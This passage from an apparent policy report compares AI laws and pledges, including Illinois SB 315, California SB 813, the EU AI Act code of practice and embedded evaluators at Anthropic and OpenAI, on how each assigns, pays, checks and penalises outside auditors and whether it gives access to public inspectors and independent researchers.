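The table compares the main AI laws and pledges with the six designs. It covers only what each law or pledge itself provides, so an auditor might still be liable under ordinary law. No American law or pledge in the table assigns auditors or pools their fees, although both were central to the Gujarat experiment. The EU comes closest to public inspection. Companies that signed the safety chapter of its code also agreed to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings responsibly.

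| Law or pledge | Neutral body assigns auditors | Pooled payment | Repeat checks | Penalty for bad auditors | Public inspectors | Access for uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Not required | Fines are for developers | No, but the state receives the reports | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Not required | Verifiers can lose approval | No, but the state can investigate auditors | No |
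| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only experts for the AI Office's own evaluations | No | The AI Office may test a model itself | Certifiers of high-risk systems can lose approval | Yes, the AI Office for general-purpose models | Partly, under the code |
| New York City hiring law | No | No | Not required | Fines are for employers | Mostly after complaints | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No, but donors fund METR | Not required, but each company admits several evaluators | No | No | No |
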